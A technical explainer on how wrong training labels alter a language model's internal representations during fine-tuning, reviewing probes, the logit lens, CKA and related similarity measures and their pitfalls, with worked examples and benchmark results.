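# How wrong labels change a language model's internal representations during fine-tuning

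## Label noise, fine-tuning, and why a score cannot show what happened inside

Fine-tuning is further training of a language model that has already learned from a large body of general text. A developer collects thousands of examples of one task, each pairing an input with the desired output, or label, and adjusts the pretrained model's weights until its outputs resemble the labels. This training treats every label as correct. When some labels are wrong but the inputs are intact, the data has label noise.

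Label noise usually lowers a model's score on a clean test, but the drop may be small, and occasionally the score rises. In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), Meta's Llama-2, a model with seven billion weights, scored one percentage point higher at judging reviews after training with 30% of the labels flipped than after training with correct ones. A score, good or bad, doesn't show how the model reached its answers. The model may compute them as it would have after clean training, or it may hold the same information in another form. Researchers therefore fine-tune two copies of one pretrained model, a clean model on correct data and a noisy model on corrupted data, and compare what happens inside them.

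### Layers, hidden states and adapters

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, or list of numbers. Each layer in a stack then revises the vectors in turn. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers, Qwen2-0.5B has 24 and Llama-2-7B has 32. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state, and in Llama-2-7B it consists of 4,096 numbers.

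Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. Attention moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes weights over that token and the ones before it, then adds a weighted mixture of their contents to the token's vector. In "the food was terrible", the vector for "terrible" can therefore include information about "food". The feed-forward part passes each vector separately through a small nonlinear network. Both parts add their output to the incoming vector, so an early layer's contribution can persist through many later layers unless one of them cancels it. After the last layer, the model normalises the vector at the final position and multiplies it by the output head, a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. This produces the logits, which the softmax function turns into probabilities for the next token.

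A language model can classify text without any added components. The prompt is a review followed by the word "Sentiment:", and the model continues with "positive" or "negative". The training loss is the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the target word. A wrong label affects training only through this loss, by changing the target word. The gradient of the loss determines how each weight should change to reduce it. When the label is wrong, the gradient pushes the output towards the wrong word, and backpropagation carries it from the output head through every layer below.

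Full fine-tuning updates all of a model's weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes them and trains a small correction to selected matrices. It replaces a frozen d × d matrix W₀ with W₀ + (α/k)BA, where B is d × k, A is k × d, and α is a fixed scaling factor. With d = 4,096 and a rank k of 16, the correction has 131,072 trainable parameters, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* used full fine-tuning for GPT-2, and adapters on the attention and feed-forward matrices for Qwen2 and Llama-2. The output heads of Qwen2 and Llama-2 had no adapters, so wrong labels could change these models' answers only by changing their hidden states.

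### Where wrong labels come from

People mislabel examples, and so do the language models that developers now use to reduce human labelling. In *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels*, Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik (2026) had two large models label the names of people, places and other entities in four datasets. The labels had noise levels between 15% and 40%. On one of the datasets, OntoNotes, a smaller model fine-tuned on such labels scored 65.5 out of 100, compared with 82.0 with clean labels. Prompting a large model to do the task directly gave 66.2, so the smaller model did about as well as the model that labelled its training data.

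Human annotation can be worse. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) checked 600 training examples from BIRD, a widely used dataset for turning questions into database queries, and had to correct 372 of them. Models trained on the original 600 were 5–12% less accurate than models trained on the corrected set. The models were trained with reinforcement learning, where the annotation decides which of the model's own answers earn a reward, so the accuracy figure does not carry over to supervised fine-tuning. The error count is still relevant because it describes the data. The noise rate that an experiment reports is also sometimes inaccurate. Zhu and Kang had to discard 16.4% of a set of mathematics answers that earlier researchers had built to be entirely wrong, mostly because the discarded answers were right.

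Unlike label noise, input noise is an error in the text the model receives, and the target stays correct. If a review begins "The fodo was terrible" and is labelled negative, the model still learns something true about reviews. It learns something false if the spelling is correct but the label is "positive". The same distinction applies to longer outputs, where label noise means a wrong answer or translation. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* changes the answer to a question about when the Eiffel Tower was built from "1889" to "the 10th century", leaving the passage intact, and pairs an English sentence about swimming at night with a French translation about strawberries. *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025) deliberately adds input noise, garbling between 25% and 100% of the training instructions to test whether models then cope better with careless users.

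### Retained, re-encoded, overridden or lost

Suppose the clean model's hidden states at layer 20 of 32 separate bad reviews from good ones along some direction. In the noisy model, one of four things may have happened to that information. It is retained if layer 20 encodes it as the clean model does. It is re-encoded if layer 20 still separates bad reviews from good ones but does so differently, so that a rule fitted to the clean model's vectors would fail on the noisy model's but a newly fitted rule would work. It is overridden if layer 20's vectors indicate "negative" for a bad review but a later layer replaces that with "positive" before the output. It is lost if nobody can recover from layer 20's vectors whether the review was bad or good.

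A model can show several of these at different depths. For example, it might retain the encoding in its lower half and re-encode it in its upper half. Loss is the hardest to establish, since an attempt at recovery may fail only because the method was too weak.

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* considers whether a model that scores well after training on noisy labels preserves the task encoding that clean training would have given it or learns a fundamentally different one. The first possibility corresponds to retained information. The second corresponds most directly to re-encoded information, but also includes the case where the old information is gone and the model relies on something else. Overriding fits neither possibility well, because the encoding survives in the middle of the network and only the answer changes. The difference would matter to anyone trying to repair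 such a model, because a small correction near the output might restore an overridden answer, while lost information has to come from new training.

### What accuracy, F1 and BLEU compute

Accuracy is the share of test inputs for which the model's answer matches the correct label. It uses only the model's most probable answer, so a probability of 0.51 for "negative" counts the same as 0.99. Averaging also hides which inputs the model got wrong. On a test of 1,000 reviews, there are about 6 × 10¹³⁹ different sets of 100 errors, and all of them give an accuracy of 90%.

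Question answering needs a measure that gives partial credit. Token-level F1 does this by comparing the words in the model's answer with those in the reference. Precision P is the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference, recall R is the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer, and F1 = 2PR/(P + R). The F1 scores are then averaged over the questions. If the reference is "1889", the answers "in 1889" and "1889 BC" both have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so both get an F1 of 0.67, although the second is wrong.

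BLEU, the usual score for machine translation, is based on the word sequences that the model's translations share with the reference translations. For sequences of one to four words, p₁ to p₄ are the fractions of the model's sequences that also occur in the references. The score is B × (p₁p₂p₃p₄)^¼, where B is a penalty that falls below 1 when the model's output is shorter than the reference. The counts cover the whole test set, so gains on some sentences can offset losses on others. The score also depends on wording. If the reference is "Il est dangereux de nager de nuit", the equally good "Nager la nuit est dangereux" shares only one two-word sequence with it, "est dangereux", and nothing longer.

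### Identical outputs from different hidden states

One might hope that with the full probabilities in hand, in place of a score, the inside of the model would follow. It does not, and the reason is short. Let h be the final hidden state and W the matrix that reads it, so that the logits are Wh. Take any invertible matrix R, which may rotate, stretch or shear the space, and build a second model with hidden state Rh and readout WR⁻¹. Its logits are

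WR⁻¹ × Rh = Wh.

For every input, the logits are unchanged, and so are the probabilities and scores. A two-dimensional example can be checked by hand. Let h = (3, 1), and let the readout take the first number as the logit for "positive" and the second as the logit for "negative". Let R swap the two numbers and then double the second, so that the new hidden state is (1, 6). A readout that takes half the second number for "positive" and the first number for "negative" again produces 3 and 1.

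The equality depends on a readout that can change along with the hidden state. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of ways to compare networks, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) report the same argument for middle layers, where a linear layer that directly follows can undo any invertible linear transformation. In a transformer, later layers may not be able to undo the change exactly, because there are normalisation and nonlinear functions in between, but training can still adapt them to the changed representation.

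When the output head W is frozen, the final hidden state h has less freedom, because keeping every logit in the vocabulary fixed would generally keep h fixed too. But a score depends only on which word the model chooses, and the choice between "positive" and "negative" depends on one number, the dot product of h with the difference between those words' rows of W. If h has 4,096 dimensions, it can move in 4,095 independent directions at right angles to that difference without changing the choice, as long as no third word overtakes them both.

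According to a theorem in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020), if two models of this type always give exactly the same probabilities, and their vectors are varied enough to span the space, then their final hidden states can differ only by an invertible linear map R. But Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that this guarantee fails when the probabilities are only nearly the same. They construct two models whose hidden states are not related by any linear map, then lengthen the readout vectors of both. As the length increases from 3 to 18, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, falls from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the correlation between the two sets of hidden states stays at 0.001 or less. Once both models are almost certain of their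 answers, the remaining answers have so little probability that they barely affect the divergence, even though their relative probabilities are what would have determined the geometry of the hidden states.

Nielsen and colleagues also saw something like this in ordinary training. Two runs of one image classifier reached test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but the similarity of their hidden states was 0.55 on a scale where 1 means equivalent. The hidden states for truck images lay between those for automobiles and ships in one run, and between those for automobiles and horses in the other. These hidden states had only two dimensions, and wider networks had more similar hidden states in separate experiments on synthetic data, so the size of the effect in a language model is unknown. The theorems cover only the final layer.

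### Equal accuracy with different errors

The converse case is easier to picture. In this made-up test, two models have the same accuracy and disagree about individual reviews.

| Review | Correct label | Clean model | Noisy model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Lovely pasta" | positive | positive | positive |
| "Cold soup, rude staff" | negative | negative | negative |
| "Not bad at all" | positive | positive | negative (wrong) |
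| "I wanted to like it" | negative | positive (wrong) | negative |
| "We'll be back" | positive | positive | positive |
| Accuracy | | 80% | 80% |

The difference in accuracy is the number of answers that went from wrong to right minus the number that went from right to wrong, so the two can cancel. Evidence that they often do comes from research on compressing language models. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) reports compressed models whose accuracy stayed within 2% of the original while 5% or more of their answers changed. In the preprint *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) examined 1,707 comparisons in public records. The compressed and original models had identical accuracy in 145 of them, but got different items right in 128 of those 145. Neither source studies wrong labels, and the rates may well differ there, but the same cancellation can happen between any two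 models.

Comparing two models item by item immediately reveals this kind of difference. It also provides evidence about their internal representations. Klabunde and colleagues point out that when two models behave differently, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole difference. For the matrix R, an item-by-item comparison would find no difference.

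### What flipped labels do to confidence

For a task with two labels one can work out what a noisy model ought to learn. Suppose that every training label has the same chance r of being flipped, and take a review that is certainly negative. Among many reviews like it, a share 1 − r carries the label "negative" and a share r carries "positive". If the model gives "negative" a probability q, its average loss on them is

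−(1 − r) ln q − r ln(1 − q),

and this is smallest at q = 1 − r. The best response to the data is to reproduce its error rate. The log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the right and the wrong label, are then ln((1 − r)/r).

| Flip rate r | Ideal probability of the correct label | Ideal log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | no upper limit |
| 10% | 0.9 | 2.20 |
| 20% | 0.8 | 1.39 |
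| 30% | 0.7 | 0.85 |
| 40% | 0.6 | 0.41 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0 |

When the flip rate r is below 50%, the correct label remains the more probable one, so an ideal model would lose no accuracy. This also holds for reviews whose label is uncertain. If the true probability of "negative" is p, the ideal noisy value is r + (1 − 2r)p, which is on the same side of one half as p, but with its distance from one half multiplied by 1 − 2r. That factor is 0.6 at 20% flips and only 0.2 at 40%, where a small error from a limited sample or imperfect training is enough to put a real model's prediction on the wrong side.

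The calculation assumes that labels are flipped at the same rate for all inputs, but real errors cluster. In one set of machine-made labels for a biomedical dataset, Merdjanovska and colleagues found that 63% of the errors were names the annotator had missed and 0.3% were names labelled with the wrong type. If an annotator mislabels most sarcastic reviews, r exceeds one half for those reviews, and the best prediction from the data is the wrong label, however low the overall error rate. The calculation also fails when a model memorises the wrong labels of particular training examples, because it then reproduces those labels instead of giving the averaged probability.

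The effect of wrong labels also depends on how many outputs a task allows. Suppose that 40% of the answers in a question-answering set are wrong and spread evenly over 1,000 alternatives. The correct answer has an ideal probability of 0.6 and each alternative has 0.0004, so the log-odds in favor of the correct answer over any one alternative are 7.3. Replacing 40% of answers at random therefore leaves the correct answer much easier to rank first than flipping 40% of binary labels does, even though its ideal probability is 0.6 in both cases.

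In the binary case, a loss of confidence requires a change in either the final hidden state h or the output head. This is because the log-odds of "negative" over "positive" equal the dot product of h with the difference between the head's rows for those two labels. A clean model that is 99% sure has log-odds of 4.6, while the ideal model trained with 40% of labels flipped has about 0.4. In GPT-2 under full fine-tuning, the output head could shrink and leave the hidden states unchanged. In Llama-2 with adapters, the head is frozen and the normalisation just before it divides out the vector's length, so the final hidden state must change direction.

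The final layer can change in this way without losing any information. If all the negative reviews move from 4.6 to 0.4 and all the positive ones from −4.6 to −0.4, a cut at zero separates them as well as before. We should therefore expect some distance between the clean and the noisy model's final layers even when every answer stays the same, and a measurement has to distinguish this contraction from re-encoding or loss of information. The usual tools are linear probes (simple classifiers trained on hidden states), the logit lens (which applies the output head to a middle layer), and centered kernel alignment (CKA), which scores how similarly two layers arrange the same inputs.

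## How the layers of two fine-tuned models are compared

Researchers compare a clean and a noisy model by running both on the same correctly labelled test inputs and recording the attention weights and hidden states at every layer. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* applies six measures to these records. Two compare attention weights, two estimate how much task information a layer contains, and two compare the arrangement of the hidden states. No single measure can establish whether information was retained, re-encoded, overridden or lost, and the paper sometimes draws conclusions that a measure's formula does not support.

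### Attention weights

A layer's attention part consists of several heads, each with its own weights, which sum to 1 at every position. Let aⱼ be the weight that one of the clean model's heads gives to token j, and ãⱼ the weight that the same head gives it in the noisy model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of weights is

D = Σⱼ aⱼ ln(aⱼ/ãⱼ).

D is zero when the two models' attention weights agree, and large when the noisy model gives almost no weight to a token that the clean model weights heavily. The paper averages D over positions, heads and test inputs to get one number per layer.

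The other attention measure keeps only the order of the tokens. It takes the k tokens with the most weight, ranks them in each model, and computes Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(k(k² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a token's two ranks. The result is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse order.

Suppose three tokens have weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 in the clean model and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in the noisy one. The divergence is 0.085, but ρ is 1 because the order of the weights is the same. If the weights are 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32 in the clean model and 0.32, 0.33 and 0.35 in the noisy one, the divergence is 0.003, but ρ is −1 because the order is reversed. A low rank correlation therefore means little when the weights are nearly equal, so one has to read the two numbers together.

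Averaging can hide a change that matters. If one of the 32 heads in a Llama-2-7B layer diverged by 1 and the others did not change, the layer's average would be about 0.03. Averaging over positions can also hide a change at the last position, which alone produces the answer to a sentiment prompt and is one of up to 256 in the paper's setup.

Attention weights also don't show what information a head passes on. The head multiplies each weight by a value vector, which it computes from the attended token's hidden state using a matrix that fine-tuning can change. Attention could therefore pass on different information even if its weights stayed the same. According to *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, the attention measures help to reveal whether a changed representation originates in altered attention patterns or in the feed-forward part. But its adapters for Qwen2 and Llama-2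 also cover the matrices that produce the value vectors and the attention output, so stable attention weights don't show that the change came from the feed-forward part.

### Linear probes

A linear probe for sentiment computes w·h + b from a layer's hidden state h and predicts "positive" when the result is above zero. The researcher fits w and b to the correct labels of some reviews, without changing the language model, and then measures the probe's accuracy on other reviews. High accuracy shows that a flat boundary in that layer's space separates positive reviews from negative ones.

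Low accuracy is weaker evidence, because a layer can contain information that a linear probe can't fully recover. Suppose a layer places bad reviews at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and good ones at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), in equal numbers. A linear probe can classify at most three of the four groups correctly, which gives 75% accuracy, even though the product of the two coordinates is 1 for every bad review and −1 for every good one.

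A probe can also make the opposite error and work out the sentiment itself instead of reading it from the layer. A probe on Llama-2-7B has 4,096 weights, enough to fit any labels for 1,000 hidden states, even random ones, provided that no state is a linear combination of the others. Its accuracy on the inputs it was fitted to is therefore not evidence that the layer represents sentiment. Accuracy on new inputs is better evidence, but if a layer only encodes which words a review contains, the probe can still learn from its own training labels that "terrible" is bad and "delicious" is good. It could then score well even if the model had not computed the review's sentiment. One control is to give each word an arbitrary label and train the same kind of probe on those labels. If the probe learns them easily, it could also have learned sentiment by itself. A second control, more useful here, is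 to fit the probe to the pretrained model before any fine-tuning. If it already scores well there, a good score in the noisy model may only reflect what the model learned in pretraining.

A good probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information, since later layers may not use the direction w. To test whether the model uses it, an experimenter has to change something inside the model and see how this affects the output. One way is activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run into another. Another is to swap a layer's weights between two models.

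### The logit lens

Question answering and translation have no small fixed set of classes for a probe to separate, so the paper uses the logit lens for these tasks. It treats a middle layer's hidden state as though it were the last one:

logits at layer ℓ = W × Norm(h_ℓ),

where Norm is the model's final normalisation and W its output head. As Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, point out, this requires no extra training. The lens therefore can't learn the task from labels, as a probe can, and a correct answer read from layer 20 is good evidence that layer 20 already contained it.

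A wrong answer is much weaker evidence, because W was fitted to the final layer. A middle layer may encode the right answer along directions that W doesn't use, and a trained probe might still recover it.

The paper summarises the lens's results over a test set with mean reciprocal rank (MRR). For each input, it ranks all the tokens in the vocabulary by their logits and finds the rank of the first token of the correct answer. MRR is the average of 1/rank over the inputs, so ranks of 1, 2 and 10 give (1 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3 = 0.53. A fall from first to second place lowers an input's score by 0.5, whereas a fall from 100th to 1,000th lowers it by 0.009. In layers where the right token is still far down the list, MRR is close to zero for both models and can hardly show any difference between them. A model can also rank the first token highly without having translated anything, because many French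 sentences begin with "Il". The paper partly guards against this by repeating the analysis on the first five tokens.

Halawi and colleagues used the lens to study wrong labels in the prompt, without any training. They gave 11 models up to 40 worked examples in which every label was wrong in a consistent way, followed by a new input, and read predictions from successive layers on 14 classification datasets. GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, averaged 37.4% accuracy when run in full and 47.7% when the experimenters zeroed everything after layer 16. With correct examples in the prompt, the same cut lowered accuracy only from 65.5% to 64.0%. In Llama-2-7B, the prediction at layer 19 was more accurate than the final output on all 14 datasets. These are cases of overriding, in which later layers replace a better answer from the middle of the network. The experiment doesn't show whether training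 on wrong labels has the same effect, because the weights never changed.

When Halawi and colleagues scored the lens's predictions on two-class tasks, they counted an answer as correct if the right label's probability exceeded its own median over the dataset. This corrects for a layer's general bias toward one word. Without the correction, a layer that always ranks "positive" above "negative" scores 50% on balanced data, even if its hidden states separate the reviews perfectly.

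Because the output heads of Qwen2 and Llama-2 are frozen, any difference in MRR between the clean and the noisy model comes from the hidden states. In GPT-2, the difference could also come from the output head.

### Cosine similarity and CKA

The remaining measures compare hidden states directly, without reference to the right answer. For one input at one layer, the centered cosine similarity is

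(h − μ)·(h̃ − μ̃) / (|h − μ| |h̃ − μ̃|),

where h and h̃ are the clean and noisy models' hidden states, and μ and μ̃ are their averages over the test inputs. It ranges from 1 for the same direction, through 0 for a right angle, to −1 for opposite directions.

Subtracting the averages matters because hidden states tend to share a large component. For example, suppose a hidden state is (10, 1) in the clean model and (10, −1) in the noisy one, and the average is (10, 0) in both. The raw cosine is 0.98, entirely because of the shared 10, while the centered cosine is −1.

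Comparing coordinates in this way makes sense only because both models started as copies of one pretrained model. Networks trained from different random starting points have no such common coordinates. For them, Kornblith and colleagues proposed centered kernel alignment (CKA) in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). Its linear version compares the models through the relations among their inputs. Let H be the clean model's table of centered hidden states, with a row for each test input, and H̃ the noisy model's. Then K = HHᵀ holds the dot product of every pair of inputs in the clean model, and L = H̃H̃ᵀ does the same for the noisy one. CKA is the cosine between K and L, treated as two long lists of numbers:

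CKA = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖) = ‖H̃ᵀH‖² / (‖HᵀH‖ ‖H̃ᵀH̃‖).

The double bars mean the square root of the sum of all squared entries. *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024) explains that rotating the whole space or reordering the neurons does not change the measure, because neither changes the dot products. Multiplying every hidden state by the same number does not change it either, because the denominator cancels the extra factor.

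*Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) recounts that CKA reliably matched corresponding layers in networks trained from different random starts, where several other measures failed. *Deconstructing deep active inference* (2023) notes that CKA can underestimate the similarity between layers of different types. This limitation doesn't affect comparisons of the same layer in two copies of a model.

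CKA is difficult to interpret in studies of label noise because it is invariant only to rotations, reflections and uniform scaling. If the matrix R from the previous section stretches one direction more than another, CKA measures a difference even though the outputs are the same.

### An illustration in two dimensions

As a made-up example, suppose a layer has two dimensions and the clean model places four reviews at (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). The sign of the first coordinate gives the correct label. The second coordinate depends on something unrelated, such as whether the review is about food or service. In the noisy model, the first coordinate shrinks to 0.5 or −0.5 and the second stays the same, so the reviews are at (0.5, 1), (0.5, −1), (−0.5, 1) and (−0.5, −1).

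A vertical line through zero separates good reviews from bad ones in both models. For every review, the cosine similarity is

(3 × 0.5 + 1 × 1)/(√10 × √1.25) = 0.71.

The two axes are uncorrelated, so CKA depends only on the spread along each:

CKA = (1.5² + 1²)/(√(9² + 1²) × √(0.25² + 1²)) = 3.25/9.33 = 0.35.

CKA falls so far because the direction with the most variance dominates it. The class axis accounts for 90% of the variance in the clean model and 20% in the noisy one. The clean model's table of similarities therefore mostly reflects sentiment, while the noisy model's mostly reflects food and service. The noisy model still encodes sentiment on the same axis, but more weakly.

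Flipped labels should produce this kind of change. If the class axis shrank in the same proportion as the log-odds in the earlier calculation (from 4.6 to 0.4) and the other axis did not change, CKA in this example would be 0.18, even though every answer would stay the same.

Rotating the clean model's states by 90 degrees instead turns (3, 1) into (−1, 3). Each state is then at a right angle to its original, so the cosine is 0. CKA is 1 because the rotation doesn't change the distances between reviews.

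CKA can also stay high when the class axis is lost completely. If the clean states vary by only 1 along the class axis and by 3 along the unrelated one, and the noisy model erases the class axis, CKA is still 0.99. The table also shows how a new probe fitted to the noisy states would score, and how a probe fitted to the clean states would score on the noisy ones without refitting.

| What the noisy model does to the clean states | Cosine | CKA | New probe | Clean model's probe |
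|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinks a large class axis from 3 to 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 100% | 100% |
| Rotates everything by 90 degrees | 0 | 1 | 100% | 50% |
| Erases a small class axis | 0.95 | 0.99 | 50% | 50% |

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* treats a low CKA as "definitive evidence" that the relational structure among the samples has fundamentally altered. This is fair as a claim about geometry, since the relative distances in the shrinking case do change a great deal. But CKA alone isn't enough to determine whether the clean model's task encoding survives, which is the paper's question, because the lowest CKA in the table occurs in the only case where the clean model's decision rule still works.

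### Outliers and small samples

A few extreme inputs can have a similar effect. Suppose 1,000 reviews are split equally among (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and a noisy model moves only one of them, from (1, 1) to (100, 1). CKA drops from 1 to 0.14, even though good and bad reviews are as easy to separate as before. If the review moves only to (30, 1), CKA is 0.68. Researchers can check for this by removing the inputs with the longest hidden states and recomputing CKA.

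Small test sets, by contrast, raise CKA. If both models' hidden states were independent random noise, with d dimensions of equal variance and n inputs, the expected CKA would be roughly d/(n + d). With Llama-2-7B's 4,096 dimensions and 1,000 test inputs, that is 0.80, even though the two representations are unrelated. The effect is much smaller for real hidden states, because most of their variance lies in a limited number of directions. With effectively 50 such directions, the expected CKA for unrelated representations would be 0.05.

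The inflation comes from the diagonals of K and L, which hold each input's dot product with itself. These entries are large regardless of what the model has learned. One remedy is to set the diagonals to zero, as the minibatch estimator in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* does. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* uses the conventional formula, which keeps the diagonals, on 1,000 test inputs per task. This bias raises the score, so it can't explain a low CKA, but a high CKA might be overstated.

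The number of inputs needed depends on the models and the variant of CKA. In tests on image models, *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that most variants, including the linear one, gave stable results with 10,000 images. A variant that gives more weight to close neighbors needed 30,000. These figures may not apply to language models, but they are well above the 1,000 inputs used here.

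### Reusing the clean model's probe

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* trains a separate probe on each fine-tuned model and compares the probes' accuracies. The paper notes that two poor representations can have equally low probe accuracy without being alike. The same is true of two good ones. In the rotation example, separately fitted probes both score 100% because each finds its own boundary. These scores show that the information can be recovered from both models, but not whether it was retained in its original form or re-encoded.

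Researchers can apply the clean model's probe to the noisy model's hidden states and compare it with a probe newly fitted to those states. If both probes work equally well, the noisy model has retained the information, at least as far as the clean probe's decision boundary is concerned. If only the new probe works, the noisy model has re-encoded the information. If neither works, the information may be lost.

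This test can also mislead. If the noisy model shifts all its hidden states by the same amount along the class axis, the clean probe might classify every review as positive, even though the axis is unchanged and only the threshold b is wrong. Refitting b while keeping w fixed distinguishes such a shift from a real change of direction. A high-dimensional layer also usually has many directions that classify the training inputs equally well, and the clean probe may use one that is specific to the first clean model's training run. The probe should therefore also be tested on a second clean model, trained with a different random seed, as a baseline. If it loses 10 points there too, a 10-point loss on the noisy model is no evidence of an effect from wrong labels.

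### Testing the measures on models trained with random labels

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for testing how similarity measures behave on real networks, since analyzing their formulas shows only what could go wrong. It puts 24 measures through six tests on graph, language and image models. One test checks whether a measure can distinguish models trained on true labels from models trained on random ones.

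The benchmark uses three language models. BERT and ALBERT are older transformers that read a whole text at once and classify it from the hidden state of a special first token, CLS. SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion weights, predicts the next token, as GPT-2 does. The team fine-tuned the models on SST2, a set of sentences from movie reviews labelled positive or negative, and on MNLI, a set of sentence pairs labelled by how the second sentence relates to the first.

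The researchers randomised 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training labels. Each randomised example got one of five new labels unrelated to the data, rather than the opposite label, so a model could learn it only by memorising that example. After checking how the models behaved, the researchers kept the groups with 0%, 75% and 100% random labels for BERT and ALBERT. For SmolLM2, they kept only 0% and 100% because they couldn't tell three groups apart. Each group had five models. The BERT models in each group started from different pretrained copies, because changing only the fine-tuning seed makes little difference to BERT. All comparisons used the last hidden layer.

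Klabunde and colleagues report the share of comparisons in which a measure rates two models from the same group as more similar than two models from different groups. They also report the area under the precision–recall curve, which treats each similarity score as a prediction that two models belong to the same group. A perfect measure has an area of 1. A measure that scores pairs at random has an area roughly equal to the proportion of pairs that come from the same group, which is 30 of 105 (0.29) for BERT and ALBERT and 20 of 45 (0.44) for SmolLM2.

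The table gives this area for CKA and some alternatives, using the CLS token for BERT and ALBERT and the last token for SmolLM2. The two Procrustes measures rotate one model's states to fit the other's as closely as possible and calculate the remaining distance. Only one first scales both sets of states to the same overall size. Aligned cosine performs the same rotation and then averages the cosines between the two models' states. Distance-table difference subtracts one model's table of distances between inputs from the other's. Neighbor overlap counts how many of an input's ten nearest neighbors the two models share.

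| Measure | BERT, MNLI | ALBERT, MNLI | SmolLM2, MNLI | BERT, SST2 | ALBERT, SST2 | SmolLM2, SST2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.75 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Aligned cosine | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Procrustes, same size | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Procrustes, original size | 0.98 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Distance-table difference | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
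| Neighbor overlap | 0.69 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 1.00 |

CKA is clearly better than chance at detecting random labels, but it is not reliable. On BERT and SST2, the closest match to the sentiment task in the noise experiments, it passes 78% of comparisons, while aligned cosine passes 100%. CKA still ranks first among all 24 measures for language when the benchmark combines its tests.

The near-perfect scores for SmolLM2 are limited evidence that wrong labels change how the model encodes sentiment. The test compares only the two extremes, models trained on true labels and models trained on five unrelated labels, and it uses the hidden state from which each model predicts its next token. The two groups have to predict different tokens from that state, so they could separate even if both encoded sentiment in the same way.

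On SST2 with BERT, the Procrustes measure that keeps the original size scores 0.86 and the one that removes it scores 0.49. In this case, size seems to carry information about random labels, and CKA discards overall size by design. On MNLI with ALBERT, though, the measure that removes size does better.

The choice of token representation matters about as much as the choice of measure. When the team averaged the hidden states of all tokens instead of using CLS, CKA's score for ALBERT on MNLI fell from 0.84 to 0.43. The distance-table difference fell from 1.00 to 0.59 on the same models, but rose from 0.52 to 0.86 for BERT. CKA's mean score over the four combinations of BERT or ALBERT with MNLI or SST2 fell from 0.72 to 0.59. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* doesn't specify which token's hidden states it uses to compute CKA, and these results suggest the choice could change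 its curves considerably.

The benchmark differs from ordinary label noise because at least 75% of the labels in its noisy language groups are random, compared with 20–40% flipped labels in the GPT-2, Qwen2 and Llama-2 experiments. We also can't tell from its pooled scores which groups CKA confused. Models trained with 75% and 100% random labels may be much harder to distinguish from each other than from a clean model.

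Another of the benchmark's tests checks whether models with similar hidden states also have similar accuracy. Klabunde and colleagues trained ten models per dataset that differed only in their random seed, and correlated the similarity of each pair with its gap in accuracy. They set the sign so that a positive correlation means more similar pairs had smaller gaps. For CKA on MNLI, the correlations were 0.18 for BERT, 0.17 for ALBERT and 0.22 for SmolLM2, none of them statistically significant. On SST2 they were −0.06 for BERT, 0.66 for ALBERT and 0.48 for SmolLM2, and the last two were significant.

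The test is hard because models that differ only by seed have nearly the same accuracy, which leaves little variation for a measure to track. It doesn't show how well a measure works on pairs in which wrong labels have lowered one model's accuracy by 20 points. On SST2, CKA correlated somewhat better with the share of inputs on which two models disagree, at 0.51, 0.58 and 0.50. On MNLI, the same correlation was −0.01 for BERT, 0.57 for ALBERT and 0.12 for SmolLM2, so a CKA score is a poor basis for predicting how differently two models will answer.

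## GPT-2, Qwen2 and Llama-2 fine-tuned on corrupted data

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* covers three models, three tasks and three kinds of corruption. For sentiment, the models classify Yelp reviews of businesses, which the paper calls movie reviews. For question answering, they read passages from SQuAD, a dataset in which each answer is a phrase in the passage. For translation, they turn English sentences from Tatoeba into French. The researchers used 10,000 training examples each for sentiment and question answering and 20,000 for translation. They tested every model on the same 1,000 clean examples per task.

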